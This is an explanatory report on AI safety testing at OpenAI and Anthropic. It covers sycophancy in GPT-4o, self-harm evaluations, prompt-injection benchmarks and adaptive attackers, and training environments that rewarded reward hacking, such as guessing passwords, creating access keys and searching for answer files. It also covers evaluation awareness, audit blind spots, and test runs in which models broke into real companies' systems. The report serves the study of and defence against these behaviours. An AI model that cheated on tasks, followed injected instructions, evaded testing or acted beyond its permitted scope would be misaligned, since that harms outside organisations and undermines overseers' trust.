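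The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good results from its tests and users. It launched the model because the users had liked it, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers find an update slightly off when nothing serious is wrong. If that happens with most updates, a lab that always held back would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch briefly for exploratory testing aimed at the complaint. For example, testers could have described bad plans to the old and new versions and compared how readily each agreed. That would probably have turned a vague impression into a specific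 finding or given OpenAI a reason to dismiss it.

Sycophancy was also a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process, which had no test for sycophancy. The case is mainly a reason to take testers' impressions seriously, but it is also a reason to include known failure modes in the standing suite.

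### What OpenAI promised and what it measures now

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to explain even small updates in future, including their known limitations.

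In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages resembling real ones. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In an early trial with real users, the main model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. A model trained this way can learn to get good scores from the grader without becoming less sycophantic. The trial with real users is better evidence because those conversations were new to the model, and the trial's result is similar to the 64% reduction on the fixed set. But if the same grader scored both, its mistakes would affect both results.

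OpenAI's published tests have since concentrated on more serious harms. When it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI said it had added emotional reliance and mental health to its baseline pre-launch safety tests. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes the simulated conversations on both subjects and on self-harm. It also mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. OpenAI had promised similar early testing, but for interested users.

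OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, measures emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. The two overlap, but a model can praise a poor business plan without making anyone emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but readers of the card can't tell whether the improvement from 2025 has lasted.

### Three changes to Claude Code

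Claude Code is Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude. In the spring of 2026, customers complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model. The changes also affected two related products, but not developers whose software called the model directly through Anthropic's API.

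Claude Code became forgetful and wrote worse code, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it became more willing to cause harm.

| Change | Dates in effect (2026) | What Anthropic's tests showed before release | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly less capable, much faster | Complaints from users |
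| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | No fault | Reports from users, then an investigation |
| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | No decline | Broader tests during the investigation |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. Its tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It tried making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic eventually restored high effort because users said they preferred it.

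The second change contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also caused reports that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

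This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and staff who used the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts each task in a new session could not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

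Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew these changes were faulty, so the test doesn't show how many harmless changes the reviewer would flag.

Anthropic's third change was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. A new line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations it ran.

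### How much broader tests would have helped

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop in quality from the new length limits. Anthropic confirmed the drop but said that only one of those evaluations showed it. Anthropic ran them while investigating complaints, so they identified a cause of a problem that people had already reported.

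The method was an ablation, in which testers remove one line of the prompt at a time and rerun the tests. This can reveal problems that appear only when changes are combined. Anthropic says the length limits hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", and OpenAI gave a similar explanation for GPT-4o. A lab is more likely to find such an interaction by removing each change in turn from the finished version than by adding each one alone to the old version.

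A 3% drop could also be chance, since someone who tests many lines on many evaluations will find some declines by luck. The drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes luck less likely, but Anthropic doesn't give the size of the evaluation or a margin of error. Reverting the line was still sensible because doing so had little downside.

Broader tests of this kind would clearly have helped with only one of the three problems, the length limits. To catch the deletion bug, Anthropic would have needed a test that left a session idle and then continued it in the version customers used. To catch the problem with reasoning effort, it would have needed to know what users wanted. A suite run on the model alone through the API could have passed throughout, because the API was unaffected. The case therefore supports broader rechecking, provided that the tests cover the whole product and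 the ways people use it.

Anthropic's planned changes fit this diagnosis. It will run a broad suite of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it will continue the line-by-line ablations. More of its staff will use the public version. It will give any change that might make Claude less capable a longer trial period, then release it to users gradually.

User complaints revealed problems the tests had missed, but slowly. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent. The complaints were also a poor guide to when the problems were present. On April 14, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some of the company's heaviest users were unhappy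 with Claude's performance. By then, Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the bug in the second, and it had not yet introduced the length limits. The most useful reports were specific examples that Anthropic's engineers could reproduce.

The same kinds of change could cause a safety failure. A shorter prompt might drop a safety instruction, as in Anthropic's example of the insurer's coding agent. A model that loses its earlier reasoning might also lose its reason for refusing a request. The next case shows how much a system prompt can affect safety.

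### Suicide and self-harm conversations with Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are a single model, and so are their 5.1 successors. Before the June release, Anthropic ran largely the same standing suite of tests as it had for its previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the share of long conversations about suicide and self-harm that each model handled appropriately. Models are listed in order of release, and margins of error are in percentage points.

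| Model | Without a system prompt | In Anthropic's consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | not available there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | not available there |

These scores can't establish the regression from Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported. Mythos 5 scored 16 points lower, and if the margins are 95% intervals, the margin on that difference is about 19 points. The evidence of a decline from Sonnet 4.6 is stronger, because the gap is 20 points and its margin is about 17. But using the best of several earlier scores as the baseline tends to exaggerate a decline. A margin of 13 or 14 points on a model's score suggests that Anthropic ran only about 50 conversations with that model.

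The decline appeared only in the longer conversations. In the test with single messages, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of risky messages, compared with 99.60% for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's policy experts also reviewed conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. They did see one improvement over Mythos Preview, which sometimes agreed too readily when a user said that nothing would ever change. Mythos 5 more often acknowledged the feeling without endorsing the belief.

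The most noticeable decline was that Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm. Clinicians dispute this advice, and research has not shown that it reduces the urge. Mythos 5 was also more likely to describe users' distress with a diagnosis they had not mentioned, such as depression. It still sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, and sometimes validated users' reasons for avoiding professional help, both about as often as before.

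Before release, Anthropic changed the consumer app's system prompt to address all four behaviours. The changes made the suggested substitutes and unprompted diagnoses less common, and partly reduced the validation of avoiding help. They had less effect on the validation of self-harm as a way of coping, and Anthropic said it might have to address that behaviour in training.

Fable 5 scored 96% with the app's system prompt and 58% without one, a difference far too large to be chance. But Anthropic wrote the prompt's new instructions in response to faults its experts had seen in this kind of conversation, so new scenarios would test the fix more fairly. The fix also reaches only people who use the app. Anthropic recommends that companies building on the API add similar safeguards, but their users depend on the companies to do so.

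Here the standing suite's score showed where to look, and the experts explained in their review what had gone wrong, in enough detail for Anthropic to write new instructions.

In the September follow-up, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than the earlier model to suggest substitutes for self-harm and more likely to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. But it still tended to imply that self-harm works as a way of coping, the fault that the June instructions had done least to correct. Anthropic added more instructions to the app, which again helped only partly.

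### The weaker answers of Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 also did slightly worse on single harmful requests. Without a system prompt, it responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 and 97.09% for Mythos 5. Its failure rate was 5.3%, up from 2.9% for Mythos 5. The margin of error on the new score was 0.73 points, so chance is unlikely to explain this decline of about two points. The self-harm conversations could not confirm even a 16-point decline, mainly because there were so few of them.

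Most of the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The model often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but then explained how to inject more safely.

Anthropic had known about this weakness for months. It had described a similar problem in Opus 4.8 and again in Mythos 5, which gave specific drug-use advice when it judged that the user would go ahead anyway. In June, Anthropic added instructions to the app's system prompt for Fable 5 to withhold details such as doses and drug combinations, but still give lifesaving information in an emergency. It also said that training future models to make this distinction was a priority.

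The repeated test shows that the instructions in the app's system prompt worked better than the training. In the app, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests, almost the same as Fable 5's 99.54%. Without those instructions, the newer model did worse. The test detected this weakness, but Anthropic still released the model and relied on the system prompt and other safeguards to limit the problem.

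The decline may be less serious than it looks from the figures. Anthropic grades this test strictly to see a wide range of possible failures, and many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged drug use. The model also refused none of the benign requests in the matching test. Someone would have to read the failed replies to judge how much of the increase in failures involves advice that could do real harm.

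### When fixed tests and live trials disagree

In August 2026, OpenAI's tests again gave conflicting results, but unlike with GPT-4o, the warning came from a fixed test. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol violated OpenAI's policies, three times the 3.3% for the model it was replacing, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant. In trials with real users, however, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the difference.

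These trials were more relevant than the one for GPT-4o because OpenAI looked for bad replies rather than relying on whether users liked the model. Even so, both results could be correct. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so a model could get worse with them but not in ordinary conversations. Conversations about serious distress also seem to be a small share of ChatGPT's traffic, and a short trial might include too few to show a change.

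A drop in a fixed test can be a false alarm. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hateful content, down from 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. OpenAI had not yet found a similar explanation for the self-harm result when it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

There was still a case for releasing the model. Its self-harm score was higher than the original GPT-5.5 Instant's 83.9%, so the update undid only part of a recent improvement. But in May 2025 OpenAI had committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when trials with users looked good. A significant drop in the self-harm score seems to be the kind of result that commitment was meant to cover. OpenAI's discussion of the drop doesn't explain why it released the model first and investigated afterwards.

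## Repeating an old test with a stronger tester: prompt injection and training environments

A regression check keeps the test the same while the model changes, so a lower score points to a worse model. A lab can also repeat an old test with a stronger tester. Anthropic's 2026 records contain two examples, one involving attacks on its agents and the other the simulated computers it trains them on. In both, the stronger tester found failures that earlier checks had missed.

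The attacks were prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions as though its user had given them.

### A fixed set of known attacks

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions. Gray Swan collected the attacks contestants submitted, removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that tended to work on more than one model. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses other software tools or operates a computer through its screen.

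A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of at least one success. The 15-try figure was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. (Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's latest model. Its successor came out in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

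Anthropic reports this benchmark only for models that contestants did not attack in the competitions, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that Fable 5.1 faced only attacks written for other models.

The benchmark had recently replaced an older one, Agent Red Teaming, which Anthropic retired because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The new benchmark had 28 scenarios in July, when Opus 5's 15-try figure was 2.0%. By September it had nine new scenarios and several hundred new attacks, and the figure had more than doubled. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 under slightly different conditions in September, but the new scenarios and attacks are the more likely reason for the rise.

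### Two adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker changes its approach based on what has worked. Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, a Gray Swan program that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts at each. It later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on a wider variety of attacks.

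The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. The number in brackets is how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. "Probes" are a safeguard that flags anything in incoming material that looks like an injected instruction.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
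|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but Fable 5.1 looks clearly better against the stronger one. The probes change the order again, because they stop most of the attacks that work on Opus 5 but few of those that work on Sonnet 5. With probes on, Fable 5.1 has the lowest attack success rate of the four models, although the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

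### Which model the attackers reached

The reversal is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because a different model answered most of the requests. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request that may involve hacking, they can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic included these fallbacks in its prompt injection tests for the first time in September, because customers experience them too.

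In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, 57% of those meant for Opus 5 and none of those meant for Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 itself answered only 369 requests, and none of those attacks worked, so every success recorded against it was against Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's July results show how much the fallback affects the attack success rate. The older attacker succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5, when no requests went to a fallback. In September the success rate against Fable 5 was 9.70%, but the fallback, Opus 4.8, answered 99% of the requests. The success rate against Sonnet 5, which had no fallback, was almost the same in both months (0.31% and 0.30%), so the attacker had probably not changed.

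With the stronger attacker, about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8, where nearly 90% of the attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests, and again no attack worked. If those requests were independent trials of typical attacks, the rule of three would put Fable 5.1's failure rate below about 0.1%.

But the filters determined which requests reached Fable 5.1. If they diverted the most effective attacks, the model's record is clean partly because those attacks never reached it. Running the same attacks with the fallback switched off would test this. Anthropic would have to run that test itself, because it now requires outside evaluators such as Gray Swan to keep the filters on as a security measure.

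The stronger attacker did reveal something new about the other models, because some of its successes were against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves, not just their fallback. Two earlier results were little guide to what a better attacker would do. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, and in July, Opus 5 had resisted all but 0.56% of the older attacker's attempts in coding.

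Sonnet 5 gives the clearest comparison of the two attackers because none of its requests went to another model in the older test. Its failure rate rose from 0.30% with the older attacker to 19.47% with the stronger one, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 7 to 36. Extended thinking made little difference against the older attacker, but switching it off roughly doubled the failure rate against the stronger one, to 40.30%.

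### How comparable the scores are

The stronger attacker's results don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. Gray Swan trained both versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks discovery with each attempt. However, the older Shade had practised only on earlier Claude models, so an attacker who could practise on the newest model might do better. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker "a useful stress test" and plans to make it the main coding benchmark.

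The fixed benchmark's 1.0% is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries, while the older attacker's 9.26% is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The scenarios also differ, since the fixed benchmark includes much besides coding. The gap between the two figures therefore can't be attributed entirely to the attackers.

Opus 4.8 allows a somewhat better comparison because it has been tested with all three kinds of attack. In July, single attacks from the fixed set succeeded against it 0.5% of the time, and the older attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts. In September, when it was the fallback for Fable 5.1, the stronger attacker succeeded in nearly 90% of attempts. The fixed set uses different scenarios from the other two tests, and filters selected the requests that reached Opus 4.8 in September, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

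The choice of test also affects which kind of task looks most dangerous. On the fixed set, Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen (4.1% after 15 tries, against 0.3% for coding). With the older Shade, the order was reversed, and only 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded in screen-based tasks. Fallbacks explain part of the reversal, since they affected just 10% of the screen-based requests. But Anthropic's September results for the stronger attacker cover only coding, so the 0.07% may not hold against a better attacker, just as Opus 5's excellent coding score from July did not.

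An attacker's strength also depends on persistence. VentureBeat, reporting on the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, said that a single attack on the model in screen-based tasks without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 90% within 12 attempts. The slower rise suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed all 200 times in others, so a lab needs to know how many scenarios were broken as well as the average rate.

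Scores can also change because of a mistake in the test. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default setting in Anthropic's software had changed. In July the published figure for Opus 5 in screen-based tasks without thinking was 0.39%. With the correct setting it was 3.57%, although the newly included fallbacks may account for some of the difference.

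### Why fixed attack sets mislead

Anthropic's cards support their warning about fixed benchmarks by citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. The study retested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. For most of these defences, the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and used ample computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

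They give two explanations. First, fixed sets are small and designers often build a defence using known attacks, so the defence may learn those examples without becoming resistant to attacks in general. Second, attackers can try something unlike anything in the set. In most uses of machine learning, a system that handles familiar cases well is useful even if it sometimes fails on unfamiliar ones, but attackers deliberately look for unfamiliar cases.

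Researchers had already seen this problem in image recognition, where simple variants of known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language model research has gone backwards in this respect because it now relies heavily on collections of old attacks. Those attacks worked on earlier models when they were published, but their success then doesn't predict which attacks will work on the next model.

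An attack's success rate also depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. One defence relies partly on a hidden instruction. An automated attack beat it 76% of the time with no information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full details. A low reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what information the attacker had.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A case counted as a success for the participants if any one of them succeeded, so the results don't compare the program with a single person. Even so, a lab can't conclude that no attack exists because its automated attacker failed to find one.

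The study's success rates should not be applied directly to Claude. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work, and they warn against comparing the rates across defences. Most of the 12 defences were research methods added to an existing model, not the full set of protections around a large developer's product. But the researchers' explanation of why a fixed set of attacks makes defences look stronger than they are should apply more widely, and the results for Sonnet 5 fit it.

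They also advise against treating automated attacks as targets for a defence to beat. That is a risk for Anthropic's new coding benchmark. If Gray Swan leaves the stronger Shade unchanged between releases, it will gradually become a fixed test like the ones before it. Developers could then learn to block its usual attacks without making their models more resistant to others.

The same caution applies to one of Anthropic's best results. With its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 web-browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each. But testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The result is good evidence that the safeguards stop attacks of that kind, but much weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who had studied them first.

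### Training environments that rewarded cheating

The other case was a test of the training material. Anthropic trains its models partly on simulated computers, where a model carries out tasks through the screen and earns a reward for completing them. A badly designed task can also reward cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. This matters for safety because a model may keep cheating after training.

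Before a new environment enters training, Anthropic's staff try to cheat it with the help of existing models. The environments used to train Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, had passed these checks. But fairly early in the training run, people reviewing the model's work noticed that some environments favoured destructive actions. For example, a small fraction of tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. A model could continue and earn the reward by guessing a common password, and in extreme cases models created new access keys to get past the screen.

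Anthropic says the original checks missed this for two reasons. It ran them with older, less capable models, which could not find some of the tricks. It also improved its checking process afterward but did not recheck the environments it had already approved.

Automated monitoring during training was not a reliable substitute. A simulated computer has many routes to the same result, and blocking one often leaves others open. Anthropic's monitoring models often couldn't determine whether an unusual route counted as cheating, which helps explain why people had to read the records to recognise the pattern.

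Anthropic then turned the discovery into a test. It gave models login screens but no passwords, in environments that had not shown the problem during training. Every Claude model it had released, as well as Mythos 5.1, tried to guess or find login details in every run, so earlier models had shipped with the same fault. Because all the models score 100%, this measure can't rank them, but the rate of more serious tampering can. Mythos 5.1 attempted such tampering in about 20% of runs.

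A further audit found other tricks, such as searching for files that contained the answers and interfering with the simulated computer. In new tests built around these tricks, Mythos 5.1 cheated about 15% of the time.

Anthropic inspected every computer-use environment in its training mixture. About half either rewarded cheating or left an accessible way to do it. The figure combines the two, so the share that had taught models to cheat may be smaller. Anthropic removed all the affected environments from future training runs until it could improve them, and added environments designed to discourage cheating. These changes came too late to affect Mythos 5.1.

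A comparison from the same training run shows that a lab can miss a problem if it monitors only an unchanged set of environments. Anthropic used an automated classifier to count episodes in which a model used or looked for login details it should not have had. The classifier flagged no Mythos 5.1 episodes in environments that had been part of training since the earliest models in the comparison. It flagged 0.43% of episodes across the full mixture, which included newer environments. That figure includes attempts the model gave up on.

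Anthropic found that weaker models can discover more of the tricks that later models use if they get much more computing time, suitable software and more specific instructions. This is useful because the model in training will often end up more capable than any model that was available to check its environments. Even so, Anthropic said in a September post that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour.

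### Separating a worse model from a better tester

When a score falls after both the model and the tester have changed, a lab can't tell which change caused the drop. It can find out by running the old and new testers on both the old and new models. The lab can then compare the models under the same tester to see whether the model has changed, and compare the testers on the same model to see how much the old one missed. Gray Swan's September results allow these comparisons for coding, though the fallbacks complicate them. Anthropic did something similar when it ran the new login test on its older models and found that they had the same fault.

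A recorded pass therefore applies only to a particular combination of model and tester. The lab should record which version of the attacker or checking model it used, how many attempts and how much computing time that tester had, and what information it had about the defences. If any of these improves substantially, the old pass is no longer conclusive, even if the model is unchanged. Repeating the test is then a form of exploration, because a stronger tester may find new failures in familiar scenarios.

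## Anthropic's automated behavioural audit and the incidents found by others

A stronger tester finds more failures, but only in the situations it tests. Anthropic's broadest safety test, the automated behavioural audit, has one model probe another in thousands of simulated situations. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping users do harm, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic discovered that Mythos 5 had broken into a real company's systems during a hacking test.

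### How the audit works

In the audit described in the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic starts with about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. Some involve attempts at misuse, and some give the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative. Others cover routine use or open-ended situations that might produce something surprising.

An investigator model works from a description to probe the model under test, called the target. It can write the target's system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, and insert replies that the target never gave. It can also rewind or restart a conversation, so one session may contain dozens. In some sessions the target uses real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code. A few sessions continue real sessions in which a model acted destructively.

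Two investigators each try the conversation scenarios once, for a total of about 4,100 sessions per target. For Mythos 5.1, the investigators were Mythos 5 and a helpful-only version of it. A separate judge, also Mythos 5, then scored every transcript out of 10 on several dozen measures.

The judge applies almost every measure to every transcript. For example, it checks a conversation about personal finance for political propaganda and harmful sexual content. This can catch a problem that nobody expected in that scenario, but it also means that a problem confined to a few scenarios barely changes the averages. If a model scored nine points worse in 20 of the 2,100 scenarios and the same in all the others, its average would change by less than 0.1 points. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

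### From discovery to comparison

When Anthropic uses the audit to compare models, it works much like a regression check, although it has no passing score. Each session is exploratory, but every model in a comparison is given the same scenarios and scored on the same measures, and Anthropic had already grouped its results under much the same headings in an earlier card. Anthropic used the scores in July to call Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, and in September to call Mythos 5.1 a slight regression from Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to help with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, but less likely to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

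The audit also keeps growing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 1,150 scenarios, 2,300 sessions and 30 measures, so the number of scenarios nearly doubled in five months. These changes make scores from different cards hard to compare, so Anthropic also runs the current version on the older models in each comparison.

Outsiders can use part of the method through Petri, an open version of the audit software that Anthropic released in late 2025. Anthropic says its internal version gives the investigator more elaborate options than Petri's original release did. Anthropic also used Petri for external comparisons in the Mythos Preview card. Bloom, another open tool Anthropic released around the same time, starts from a description of one behaviour and generates scenarios to measure it, so it is better suited to measuring a suspected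 failure than to finding an unforeseen one.

A reused test can also become a target for training. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game their alignment benchmarks. Anthropic says that, with marked exceptions, its alignment tests don't share tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. This should prevent a model from memorising the audit, but its behaviour could still improve only in situations similar to those tested.

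### What the audit can miss

The September card lists seven blind spots:

- Simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, because Anthropic chooses them to be revealing or dangerous rather than typical.
- Flaws in the simulated computers can tip the model off that the setting is fake, and it may then behave differently.
- The audit has limited coverage of very long sessions, although a model may take many turns to be talked into misbehaving.
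- The investigator plays the other agents in multi-agent scenarios, and real agents may interact differently.
- Most sessions are in English, so the scores give too little weight to failures that are more common in other languages.
- The audit uses jailbreaks mainly to look for misuse, not to see whether a jailbroken model becomes misaligned in subtler ways.
- The audit has too few impossible tasks, which sometimes lead a model to look for holes in its sandbox, the sealed environment that is supposed to contain it.

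Anthropic has some evidence that the second blind spot matters. In one long simulated conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 responded well to a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody mentioned a test, but when Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into plain language, the output included "reward-model scoring example". These translations can contain fabricated details, so this is only weak evidence that the model was treating the conversation as a test.

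Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but said the list of blind spots omitted gaps staff had identified, such as thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that staff had mainly discussed behaviours too rare to characterise well in any feasible number of sessions, which it considers an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

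The session counts support Anthropic's point about rarity. Each scenario gets only about two sessions, so a failure that occurs in 5% of attempts at one scenario has about a 90% chance of being missed (0.95²). Even for a failure that could occur in any scenario, 4,100 clean sessions would only show that the rate is below about 0.07%, by the rule of three. Thin coverage is a separate problem, which Anthropic can reduce by writing more scenarios.

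A model might also deliberately misbehave only rarely, to avoid being caught in testing. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to take a specified harmless action 1% of the time. It took the action only when the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making one. It never did so in 4,000 attempts without either, so this way of evading tests seems difficult for current models.

### The incidents in cybersecurity tests

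On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. By the time of publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

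All three incidents happened in exercises built by the testing company Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, they did. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's products because the exercises were meant to measure the models' full ability.

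Two more cases came to light in August:

| Model | What happened | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of company data | Anthropic, in its July search |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Anthropic, in its July search |
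| Internal research model | It broke into one company's application and stopped when it realised the company was real | Anthropic, in its July search |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to give up, then entered an outsider's machine | Anthropic, in August, while preparing transcripts for METR |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It took unauthorised actions on the internet, which testers had deliberately let it use | The UK's AI Security Institute |

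The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January. Anthropic missed it in July because the AI agents it used for a quick search overlooked some runs with internet access. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

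Anthropic's internal evaluations did not catch the recent incidents, as the September card says. The card also says that external evaluators caught them, but Anthropic's own accounts show that the company found four of the five incidents in the table by searching old records, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

### Why the tests and monitors missed them

Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. The runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. After the first three incidents, Anthropic published a list of blind spots that includes long sessions and impossible tasks.

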